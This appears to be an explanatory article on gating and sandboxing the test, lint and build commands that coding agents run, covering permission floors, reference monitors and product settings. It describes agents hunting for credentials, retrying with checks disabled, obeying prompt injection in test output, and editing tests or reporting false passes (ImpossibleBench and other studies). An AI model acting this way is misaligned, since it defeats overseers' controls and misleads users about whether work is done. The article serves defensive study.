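# Policy-gated and sandboxed execution of verification commands for autonomous agents

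## What an agent's verification commands are and why running them is risky

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs and add features, often without watching each step. To find out whether a change works, the agent runs verification commands, which are the ones a programmer would run: a test suite, a type checker, a build, or a linter (a program that inspects source code for likely errors). Policy-gated and sandboxed execution means that software checks each command against rules before it starts and limits what the process can reach while it runs.

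The harness is the program around the model. It sends requests to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the runtime that sequences an agent's steps, validates outputs and manages failures. The paper gives the example of an agent that adds a feature to a large repository, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. One part of the harness, the controller, decides whether a command from the model runs and with what permissions. It is ordinary code, separate from the model.

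Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, argues that an agent without a check stops when the work looks done, leaving the user to find every mistake. If the agent can see whether a check passes or fails, it can correct its work and try again. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* says feedback is slower in traditional development, where it arrives from the automated build minutes after a change, from a tester days after and from production weeks after. This advice comes from a vendor and isn't backed by measurements, but the reasoning would apply to any agent. Forbidding an agent to run anything is the simplest safety measure, but it leaves the user with untested code.

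### From request to process

An agent is asked to fix a bug in a Python web service where the page that lists a customer's orders always leaves out the last one. The agent edits one file, then runs the linter and the unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Both pass. It then runs an integration test, which checks the service together with a real database. This test fails because it needs a package from the internet that nobody has installed and a local database that the agent has no permission to reach.

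Every one of those commands goes through the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with the controller's decision made explicit it runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt, which holds the user's task, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. One of these is a shell tool, with fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit.
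2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. For the unit tests the request names the shell tool and the command `pytest tests/unit` (pytest is a common Python test runner).
3. The controller decides whether the command may run, and with what permissions.
4. If it may, the harness starts a process on the machine.
5. The harness adds the process's output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message in place of a request.

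Between steps 2 and 4, the model can propose a tool call but cannot execute it (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, *From model to agent*, 2026). In the hosted service they describe, the harness also limits how much output it returns. It keeps the beginning and end of a long log and marks the gap, so the model may never receive the middle of a failing test run.

Codex also includes text in the prompt that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask for permission. This text helps the model make sensible requests, but it does not enforce any restrictions. Bolin writes that, as of January 2026, the Codex sandbox applied only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are external programs that give an agent more tools through a standard protocol, had to supply their own protection. A team that runs its tests through such a server cannot assume that the sandbox covers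 them.

### A routine command runs whatever the project contains

The command `pytest tests/unit` can run different code each time. Pytest imports the test files, the web service's modules and any file named `conftest.py`, a setup file that it loads automatically. The agent may have just edited any of these, and they import packages written by third parties. Unless restricted, the test process has the same access as the user's account, including private files, saved credentials and the network. Most linters only parse the source, but a test run can in effect execute arbitrary code.

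Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, sets aside some of the user's standing permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists these as blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python, and package managers' "run" commands. All of them grant arbitrary code execution, and Anthropic concedes that any such list is incomplete. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt; 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A rule that allows every pytest command permits nearly as much as a rule for Python, though it looks narrower.

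Permission to edit files and permission to run tests can each look harmless, but they are more dangerous together. In the March 2026 design, auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project without review because a person could inspect the edits later through version control. A test run executes those edits before anyone has inspected them. To address this, Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to judge what a command will actually do, including what is in any file the agent has written and is about to run. A rule that matches only the text of the command can't detect harmful code in that file.

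### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's threat model gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Each could turn up in the repair of the web service.

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal but goes further than its user would approve. Finding no local database, it takes the password for the team's staging database from a settings file and points the test there.
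- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It empties a database named `orders_test` before a run, taking it for a private copy, while a colleague is using it.
- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in content the agent reads steer it away from its user's task. The documentation of the missing package includes a line that tells AI agents to skip failing tests, and the agent complies.
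- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. A model that valued a passing result above a working service might quietly weaken the failing test and report a repair.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see the fourth in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. The first two come from experience, and in several recorded incidents the agent acted just after something had gone wrong. One agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with the check switched off. In a case that Anthropic published in August 2026, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to post the same report to a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. A handful of incidents chosen by a vendor can't establish a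 rate, but they suggest that a failed check is the kind of obstacle that leads an agent to improvise. The integration test presents two such obstacles at once.

The controller usually cannot determine why an agent requested a command. An agent trying to be helpful and an agent under an attacker's influence may request the same command to get the staging password. Anthropic's approach blocks the action regardless of the cause, which seems right for a controller because the damage to the staging database is the same either way.

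Verification exposes an agent to prompt injection because test output enters the prompt in step 5 of the loop, and that output can contain an error message from a stranger's package or text from a downloaded data file. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that agents have to follow some of the instructions they come across, such as a tool's documentation, so filtering out every instruction would not work. They compare the problem to dynamic code loading, in which a program takes in new code while it runs. Web browsers handle this by tracking which address a script came from and confining the script. An agent has no reliable record of where an instruction originated, and nothing inside the model confines the instruction's effect.

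Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to measure how often such attacks succeed by running 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and the average success rate without that protection was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. These figures need caution because Anthropic makes one of the products tested, the attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model rather than the models under test, and the scenarios ran through a browser integration, so they are only indirect evidence about text planted in a test log. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences which rely on the model to ignore malicious instructions can remain brittle when the attacker adapts. A low success rate is a good reason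 to prefer one model over another, but it doesn't justify leaving credentials where a test can reach them.

### What a command can touch, and when someone must be asked

Every design for running these commands has to answer two questions, which UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, separates clearly: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The answer to the first is a boundary that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The answer to the second determines which actions wait for a decision. Codex has one setting for each. Claude Code's permission rules address both at the level of the tool call, and an optional sandbox adds a boundary underneath. (The slides carry no date, and both products change monthly, so the current documentation takes precedence.)

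Rules on an agent's tool calls do not restrict the processes that those calls start. For example, a rule can block the agent's file-reading tool from opening the directory that holds the user's login keys, but that rule does not stop a test process from opening the same files.

Three mechanisms control verification commands, and all three apply to `pytest tests/integration`. The first is the policy gate, a check the controller makes before any process starts. The gate returns allow, ask or deny. In this project, a rule allows pytest in the project directory, so the command starts.

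The command runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the command and every process it launches. In this example, they can write only to the project directory and a temporary directory, and they cannot open network connections, even to the same machine. When the test code tries to connect to the database, the operating system blocks the connection, the test fails, and the error goes back to the model. The gate could not have detected the connection attempt in advance because the command's text does not mention a database.

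The model now requests the same command with access to the database's port. A request for more than the normal permissions is an escalation, and this time the gate returns "ask". The harness sends an approval request to a person or to a reviewing model, a second model that answers in the person's place. If the request is approved, the test runs in the same sandbox with access to that port added. Nobody is present during an unattended run, so the reviewing model decides or the request fails. The permission floor, the set of restrictions that hold in every mode, should deny some requests outright, before they reach a person or the reviewing model.

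Installing the missing package requires a separate escalation that needs more care. Agents need to install packages, but Xu and colleagues note that unrestricted internet access can expose information to outside sites, reach sensitive internal systems and make credential leaks harder to guard against. Access to a single package index is a much narrower permission than access to the whole internet.

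A sandbox does not take a command's purpose into account. A test that deletes a day's uncommitted work inside the project directory stays within the sandbox's limits. Human approval can cover this weakness, because a person can judge purpose, but only if they read the request. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals must be for harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it would still be unwise to rely on approval alone to protect a production password from a test process.

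### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Both questions are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused.

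For the web service, least privilege means different permissions for different commands. The linter needs to read the source, the unit tests also need to write temporary files, and the integration test needs the database. A single set of permissions for the whole session, wide enough for the integration test, would give the linter database access it doesn't need. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that least privilege is hard to apply to agents in general because a phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can declare its permissions in advance, while an agent's needs depend on a task that the user states in ordinary language and may change. Verification commands are an easier case because a project has a short list of them, and its maintainers can write down what each one needs before any agent starts.

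The other idea is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) proposed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the United States Air Force. He considered a malicious user who already has legitimate access to a computer and can run programs on it. A test process running under a programmer's account is in a similar position. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

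Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but this check was not always invoked, because it stopped whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not meet the requirements either, because with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

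The same requirements apply to a coding agent's defences. A policy gate checks the request once but not the thousands of file operations that a test run then performs, so on its own it fails the requirement of constant invocation. A sandbox comes much closer to meeting that requirement, since the operating system checks each operation that the limits cover. It does less well on size, because a modern kernel is far larger than GCOS III. Neither mechanism is safe from tampering if the agent can edit the file that holds the controller's rules.

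A language model would make a worse monitor than any of these because text in its prompt can change its behaviour and nobody can analyse the model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a monitor correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. A reviewing model may still catch dangerous requests that fixed rules would miss, but deterministic code must limit what a test process can reach.

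## Setting the permission floor and keeping it out of the model's control

The permission floor is the set of restrictions that hold in every mode and that no model output, project file or approval can loosen. Other rules in the controller can change from day to day, as when a programmer allows pytest in one project or approves access to a database port for one run. In the repair of the web service, the floor might forbid commands from reading the staging password or the programmer's login keys, changing the controller's rules, or running outside the sandbox.

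### The floor as a formula

An action here means a command together with the permissions it would run with. `pytest tests/integration` without network access and the same command with access to the database's port are two different actions. The definition uses three sets of actions:

- F: the actions the controller could ever permit.
- P: the actions the rules allow at the moment.
- G: the actions someone has granted on request.

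An action *a* runs only if *a* ∈ F and *a* ∈ P ∪ G. The floor forbids everything outside F. F₀ is the set F at the start of a run, and Fₘ is the set after the model has produced some text *m*. The floor holds if Fₘ ⊆ F₀ for every possible *m*, that is, if nothing the model writes can enlarge F.

The term "permission floor" can be misleading because the floor is a minimum level of restriction. It therefore limits the agent's power, and raising it makes F smaller.

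A mistaken approval can add an action to G, but it has no effect if the action lies outside F. The worst single action a session can take is therefore the worst action in F, however poor the judgements. Keeping the allow list P short gives much less protection than limiting F. If P contains only the linter but F contains everything, one careless approval can let any command run.

The formula evaluates actions one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of several small bank transfers that are each under a limit but together exceed it. Similarly, a coding agent could copy customer records into a temporary directory with one command and upload the directory with another. Something also has to enforce F at the point where the action happens, so most floors need a sandbox as well as a policy gate.

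### Why the controller should own the floor

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions drawn mainly from one desktop harness that Joshi built. It lists six kinds of input that a harness should treat as data until its permission layer decides otherwise: the model's output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is present. An agent repairing the web service encounters several of these within minutes as it reads the repository, a test log, and the missing package's documentation.

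If untrusted text can influence a model's output, that output must not determine what the agent is permitted to do. Joshi calls it "a request, not a decision". In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a harness on the same division, in which the model proposes an action and the host program authorizes it. They claim that this makes an agent easier to govern and inspect, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

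Permission rules do not constrain an agent that can edit them. If the controller's rules sit in a project file that the agent may edit, the agent can add a rule that allows the command it wants and then repeat the request. An overeager agent might do this without malice, treating a restrictive settings file as a bug to fix. One of Christodorescu and colleagues' case studies is an attack that made the Amp coding agent run arbitrary commands, which they class as a failure of tamper resistance. Joshi requires that saved grants go only into a file that the model cannot write in any mode, and tests this by attempting the write both with the agent's file tools and from a sandboxed shell. Writes from the shell must be blocked too, because a test process could otherwise change a file that the editing tool cannot.

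The last premise is that prompts and training can only make an action less likely, while enforcement makes it impossible. For example, a prompt instruction never to read the staging password reduces the chance that the model will read it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the guarantee from training as conditional and statistical because it depends on the inputs and the context. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which presents a method for specifying how business agents should behave, places prohibitions at a control point outside the model for this reason.

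The conclusion doesn't depend on attackers. An agent that read only its own team's text would be safe from prompt injection but could still be overeager or mistaken, and a permission floor in the prompt would only make forbidden actions less likely. The claim that an external controller makes them "impossible" is weaker, because it assumes that the controller has no bugs and that its author wrote the right rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism among them assumes an honest policy author. None of them deals with mistakes in the policy itself.

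### Refusals come before everything else

Several layers of a harness can have a say in one request. A mode is a named setting for how much the agent may do unasked, and a hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. The floor survives only if the controller consults them in the right order:

1. Refusals: deny rules, protected paths and forbidden exits from the sandbox. A match ends the matter.
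2. The mode.
3. Hooks.
4. The reviewing model or other automatic checker.
5. An approval request to a person.

The later steps can be reordered without weakening the permission floor, but refusals must come first, and no later layer may turn one into permission. Joshi's own harness did not fully meet this rule when tested. The catalogue lists several ways to break it: a hook answers "allow" and overrides a deny rule, a skill (a package of instructions with its own list of permitted tools) gets one of those tools past a deny rule, or an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. In each case, the code treats a permission and a refusal as equals and uses something else to decide between them. A single function that returns at the first refusal avoids this, though a reviewer has to read all of it to confirm the order. Numeric priorities are more flexible but easier to get wrong.

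The Open Agent Passport, a specification in which a signed record lists what an agent may do, has an algorithm with this shape. As Uchibeke sets it out, the check asks whether the passport is active, whether it lists the requested capability, whether a policy for that capability exists, whether someone has verified the agent's identity strongly enough, and whether any rule in the policy objects. A failure at any point returns a denial, and so does a missing policy. Only a request that passes every test can go to a person, so nobody has to answer a question about an action that the rules forbid. (In March 2026 the specification included the approval step, but the reference implementation did not.)

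### Who may loosen a rule

The controller takes rules from the user, the user's organization and the project. Project settings are stored in the repository, so anyone who can write to the repository can change them. If the harness gives all three sources equal authority, anyone with write access can also expand the agent's permissions.

Folder trust deals with this by recording the person's decision that the files in a folder may configure the agent. Joshi argues that before that decision, no project file may widen what the agent is allowed to do. An allow rule is the most obvious way to widen it, but a project file can also add directories, change the default mode, alter the sandbox or set environment variables. Restrictions can apply before the folder is trusted, because a needless one causes some inconvenience at worst. In the formula, trusting a folder lets its files add to P but leaves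 F unchanged.

Nothing in the folder should run before the decision either. Rashidi records two patched flaws in Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111 could execute an untrusted project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The other flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository send out data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed trust. A harness can prevent this class of flaw by loading nothing from the project that names a program, an address or a permission until the user has answered.

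Trust can also become outdated. A programmer trusts the web service's folder on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague's commit changes what one of its hooks does. Joshi ties trust in a hook to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes. The catalogue leaves a gap because the hash covers the hook's configuration but not the script that the configuration names. Joshi concedes that folder trust also inconveniences honest teams. The allow rules that a team shares through its repository have no effect for a newcomer, who has to answer a prompt for every command until they trust the folder or write personal rules.

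### Claims inside a tool call

A tool call is text from the model, so nothing in it can grant permission. Some harnesses give the shell tool a flag that disables the sandbox. The controller should treat a call with this flag as a request to run the command without a sandbox. It refuses the request if that action is outside F, and otherwise handles it as an escalation. If the call's description includes a claim that the user has already approved the command, the controller should ignore the claim and check its own record of grants.

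There is evidence that such claims work on models. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest with cash prizes, using 14 models as payment agents in a simulated bank. In 103 of the attacks, the attacker pasted in a forged receipt showing that a verification tool had already approved the payee. When Uchibeke replayed these forged-receipt attacks as whole conversations with no outside check, 111 of 1,441 runs paid someone the policy did not permit, and seven of the 14 models were affected. A check that compared the actual recipient with the permitted list reduced this to 0 of 1,234. The check did not use the conversation as input, so the forged receipt could not affect it. An attacker could try the same thing on a coding agent by adding a line to a test log claiming that the user has approved database access.

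### Floors in Codex and Claude Code

Both products let an organization set limits from outside the session. In Codex an administrator can install a file named `requirements.toml`, which OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes as of 6 June 2026. The team behind the web service might use this one:

```
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]

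[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh", "~/orders/staging.env"]
```

The first line excludes the mode with full access to the machine, the second excludes running without approval requests, and the last hides the login keys and the staging password. If a user chooses a forbidden value, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies them. Administrators can add rules for particular commands, but these can only be set to "prompt" or "forbidden". When they conflict with the user's own rules, the strictest rule applies, so the administrators' command rules can only add restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (26 May 2026), managed network rules similarly don't turn the network on where the sandbox keeps it off.

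OpenAI's page also shows two gaps. On native Windows, the ban on reading covers the agent's own file tools but not processes started by shell commands, so a pytest run could still open the login keys. The second gap affects organizations that deliver their requirements from OpenAI's servers. If the download fails and Codex has no valid cached copy, it continues without the requirements, so they are not a true floor. A requirements file installed on the machine doesn't depend on the download, so a team that needs a guaranteed floor should keep its essential limits there.

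Settings that the requirements file leaves out stay unconstrained. Permission profiles (named bundles of access rights) have a safer default. OpenAI's *Permissions* (2 July 2026) states that once administrators list the profiles they allow, Codex denies all others, including any that a future version adds. For a product that changes monthly, an allowlist will stay effective longer than a blocklist.

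Claude Code's equivalent is a managed settings file. An example in Anthropic's documentation of 31 August 2026 denies reads of an environment file and a secrets directory, turns off the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files and from the command line. The last setting is needed because, according to Anthropic as of 4 June 2026, managed settings outrank all others but permission rules from different sources merge, so an allow rule in a project file would otherwise still apply. An Anthropic example dated 26 May 2026 also denies commands that start with `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network, but a test can still open a connection without it.

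A safeguard isn't part of the floor if a mode can remove it or a person can approve the action it guards against. Claude Code protects the directories `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.claude`, which holds Claude Code's project settings. According to Anthropic, bypass mode skipped the permission prompts for writing to them as of 17 June 2026. A command that deletes the root or home directory still produced a prompt in bypass mode as of 25 May 2026, which Anthropic calls a circuit breaker against model error. A person can approve the deletion, though, so the action is still in F. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside an isolated environment such as a container, which then has to supply the floor.

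### How much the Open Agent Passport result supports

Rashidi's review reports that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% when the Open Agent Passport enforced a strict policy. The figures come from Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the Passport's reference implementation. They are from a contest in which participants tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. On the easiest tier, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, while none of 879 succeeded on the hardest, which offered a $5,000 prize.

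These numbers are little evidence that a policy can separate good payments from bad ones. The easiest tier permitted transfers to any recipient, so the check had almost nothing to refuse. The hardest tier gave the agent no ability to pay and a limit of zero dollars, so stopping every payment there shows only that the enforcement worked. Participants also chose their own tiers, so the two groups may have differed.

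Uchibeke's replay in September 2026 is a better test because three of its levels permit some recipients and forbid others. At those levels, the models without the check sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, they did so in 0 of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 runs still included a successful payment, so the check was not blocking everything. The 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Attacks from the same session resemble each other, so Uchibeke counts sessions when estimating how high the true failure rate with the check could be. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is 0.38% for 790 sessions. Every request in the data came from an attack, so the study does not measure how often the check would block an ordinary customer.

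For this result, Uchibeke assumes that the harness calls the check before every tool call, that the policy engine runs deterministically, and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. An attacker who controls the harness can skip the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the decision off the agent's machine, which puts the policy out of reach of processes on that machine.

Verification commands are also harder to check than payments. A payment request includes the recipient and amount, which are most of what a policy needs, but the text of a pytest command reveals very little about what it will do. Uchibeke says the replay is not evidence about code execution. The result supports placing the check outside the model, but a test run still needs the sandbox.

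### Three objections

Critics of fixed rules point out that the right permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a browser agent told to comment on one issue in a project tracker, which requires write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Michael and Roesner (2026) argue in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the right permissions also depend on the user. A rule that passport details may go only to recognized airlines would block someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would still let the agent share the details of someone who never wants them shared.

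This is a good objection to fixing P for everyone, but a much weaker one to fixing F, which only has to exclude actions that no legitimate task needs. For example, no repair of the orders page requires the agent to rewrite the controller's rules. F therefore remains wide. Some tests must empty a test database, so F still permits emptying `orders_test` and does not protect the colleague who was using it. Fitting permissions to context is also an unsolved problem, and the outer limit should not have to wait for that research. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for user-set permissions, checking for low user effort, a formally grounded policy and deterministic enforcement. Twelve systems addressed the first, eleven the second and twelve the third, but none fully achieved all three.

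A second objection is that a capable model judges better than any rule, and some evidence supports it. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool that tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden shell commands and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. In Uchibeke's replay, five of the 14 models sent nothing to a forbidden recipient even without the check. Uchibeke replies that these five still requested payments at rates similar to the rest, and that a model's rank at the level that allowed any recipient did not predict which models failed elsewhere. A model's good record also stops applying once the developer retrains the model.

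Lists of forbidden command text are fragile, which is a reason not to build a permission floor from them. A sandbox that hides the staging password works however the command is written. Comparing the floor with the model's judgement matters only for the few actions outside F. Those should be actions that do severe damage and for which context almost never changes the answer, so good judgement adds little and a rare error does great harm. Inside F, a better model does reduce harm, and a harness should use one.

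The objection that protection annoys people is the hardest to dismiss, because people switch off protection they find tiresome. Michael and Roesner note that users overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. In the commercial agents they examined in May and June 2026, users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or user control. Joshi found that none of the tested harnesses with a most permissive mode kept the sandbox on in that mode, so someone who switches to it only to get fewer prompts also loses the sandbox.

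A floor needs no approval prompts because it blocks commands outright. Much of the annoyance comes from a narrow P, which a team can widen without changing F. Joshi suggests a permissive mode that skips approval requests but keeps the sandbox and the hard refusals. In that mode, however, a tool that starts its own sandbox fails inside the existing one and needs a retry with approval. F itself can also block necessary work. An administrator can disable bypass mode in one product, but a frustrated programmer may switch to another that has no limits. Before enforcing a floor, a team should run the project's own tests, linter and build under it and fix whatever breaks.

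### Who sets the limit and who judges within it

All three objections concern judgement in particular cases, and the answer to each leaves room for that judgement. Setting F is a separate task, and OpenAI (2026) describes both in its 8 May account of how it uses Codex. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override, including which sandbox modes a session may use. Within those requirements, a reviewing model handles requests to go beyond the sandbox. It can approve low-risk requests, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorization.

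OpenAI's rules also let some routine commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. Limiting a session's sandbox mode therefore does not by itself keep every command inside the sandbox, and F is wider than it appears from the list of permitted modes. Anyone writing such a file needs to work out which exceptions it still allows.

A programmer working alone has to do both jobs, but can do them at different times. They write the floor before the session, in a file the agent cannot change, and answer approval requests during it. The approval request should not include a button that changes the floor. Otherwise, a persuasive request could lead them to enlarge F when they most want the test to pass. To let the integration test use the staging database, they would have to leave the session, open the file and edit it themselves.

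## Choosing the checks and deciding who starts them

The permission floor rules out actions that no task needs. A team still has to choose its agent's verification commands and decide how much access to give each one. The right amount of access depends on what code the command executes, which is hard to tell from its name. ESLint, the usual linter for JavaScript, can load its settings from a file that is a JavaScript program, so linting a stranger's project can run the stranger's code.

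### What each kind of check executes

The third column of this table assumes that the command runs under the programmer's own account with no sandbox.

| Kind of check | Example | What it can change | Least access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only read files | A formatter in check mode, a linter without plugins | Nothing except its own cache | Read the project |
| Analysers that load project plugins or configuration | ESLint, a type checker with plugins | Anything the account can, because plugins are ordinary code | Read the project and its packages; write to a cache folder; no network |
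| Test runners | `pytest tests/unit` | Anything the account can, including the source and the tests | Read the project; write to a temporary folder; no network or credentials |
| Builds | Maven, `make` | The same, plus the program that later checks will run | Read the source; write to an output folder; no network once the dependencies are on disk |
| Package installation with install scripts | `pip install`, `npm install` | The same, plus the packages that every later check loads | Write to the project's package folder; reach one package index; no credentials |
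| Integration tests that need a network, database or container service | `pytest tests/integration` | The same, plus data in any service it can reach | As for a test runner, plus one port to a disposable database |

A linter moves from the first row to the second when someone adds a plugin to its configuration. If the agent can edit that configuration, it is safer to give every analyser the limits in the second row.

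Even listing tests without running them executes code. Pytest imports the test modules to collect the tests (Matter, 2026, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*), and importing a Python module runs its top-level statements.

Some integration tests start their own database in a container, which requires access to a container service, usually Docker. On an ordinary Linux machine, Docker access is close to administrator access. The controller can avoid granting it by starting the database itself and giving the test only a port and a throwaway password.

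The checks that execute the least code give the weakest evidence that it works. Matter cites an evaluation in which 90% of automatically configured Python projects passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when a program imported the packages. In another benchmark, 102 of 181 failures happened because the agent stopped after a check that didn't fully cover the task. Tools that only read the code are good for quick feedback after each edit, but some check has to run the behaviour the agent changed before anyone accepts a repair.

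### Commands the agent composes and checks the controller holds

In one arrangement, the agent writes its own commands and a policy gate checks each one. A tutorial from Baeldung, a programming site, configures Claude Code this way for a Java project. Its settings allow every command that begins with `mvn` (the build tool Maven), require approval for commands to GitHub's command-line tool, and deny `git push`. The agent can run a single test with detailed output, or try a build option that nobody foresaw, without waiting for approval. This is most useful when the agent is diagnosing a fault.

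But a rule this broad permits almost anything, and the agent also chooses what counts as the check. *Echo* (2026), a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs, has a model work out the command for one test and run it. In early trials with an unrestricted shell, the model sometimes edited project files to get a particular result, or ran the whole test suite and reported an unrelated failure. The prompt now forbids both.

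In the other arrangement the controller holds a list of named checks. The model asks for "unit tests", and the controller supplies the program, arguments, folder, environment and time limit. For the web service, an entry might look like this (the format is only an illustration):

```
[checks.unit-tests]
program     = "/opt/orders-env/bin/pytest"
arguments   = ["tests/unit"]
folder      = "/work/orders"
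environment = { TZ = "UTC" }
time_limit  = "5 minutes"
selector    = "one file in tests/unit"
```

The program is a full path to a copy of pytest that the agent cannot overwrite. With the bare name `pytest`, the harness would run whichever file of that name came first on the search path. The environment contains only the listed variables, because pytest also accepts options from environment variables. The model can use the selector to narrow the check to one file, after the controller confirms that the file is in the right folder.

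*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, requires a test script with a similar interface. One action lists the test files, and another runs a chosen file and returns the numbers of tests collected, passed, failed and skipped. The script must still return a valid report when a test fails, so that the caller can tell a failing test from a broken check.

The same idea works for other tools. As of version 0.15, initorigin's *IO Harness*, a library for building agents, gives the model five git operations. The model supplies file paths and a commit message, and the library builds the rest of each command, so the model can't request a push through these tools. The library's general rule for running programs checks only the program's name, so it can't distinguish a git command that reads the history from one that overwrites it.

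Named checks make the gate's decision simple, because a request either matches an entry on the list or doesn't. Each entry can have its own sandbox limits, and results from different days are comparable. But an agent that can only ask for "unit tests" can't turn on detailed logging or test a guess with a short script, and someone has to update the list as the project changes. Naming a check also doesn't make the code it runs any safer.

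Combining the two makes sense for most projects. The agent composes its own commands inside a tight sandbox while it works, and the controller uses its named checks to decide whether to accept the result. Named checks alone are better for projects that can't be sandboxed or whose tests need a sensitive service.

In Baeldung's tutorial, a small program confirms before any work begins that the project is on the right branch with no uncommitted changes and that Maven is available. It exits with 0 for a pass, 1 for a broken rule and 2 for incorrect use. After the work, a second model reruns the tests and the style checker in a fresh context. However, the first program runs only if a model follows the written instruction to start it, and the second model may work on the same copy of the files, since a fresh context only guarantees a new conversation. The controller could start both checks itself,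 running the final one whenever the model returns a message instead of a tool request.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) implements this kind of ordering in ordinary code. A phase of work cannot end until the required reviews and a clean security scan are on record. The record of which tests cover which requirement is weaker because it relies on the agent to report it, and Madatha calls this part an "honor-system component".

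### Agents that pass the check without fixing the fault

An agent that can edit the tests, the test configuration or the build scripts can make a check pass without fixing the fault. This is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because honest and dishonest passes produce the same output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification will fail these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of tasks taken from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54%, despite instructions to stop and report any faulty test.

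When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Read-only tests were a compromise. Agents could read them, but the researchers reverted any edits before scoring, and performance on the solvable tasks recovered.

Read-only access to the tests helps more with some models than with others. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, which read-only access blocks. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in ways it doesn't block, by writing code that detected the test's input, returned different answers on successive calls, or created values that compared as equal to anything.

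The models in this study date from 2025, and the tasks offered no honest way to pass, so 54% is not an estimate for everyday repairs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work, built from real code changes. An automated review of one internal model's attempts found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the machinery that runs them in 8.25%. These attempts succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall. The team interprets the lower success rates as a sign that its hardened test environment made tampering less rewarding. That may be right, but agents may also tamper more often on tasks they are already failing.

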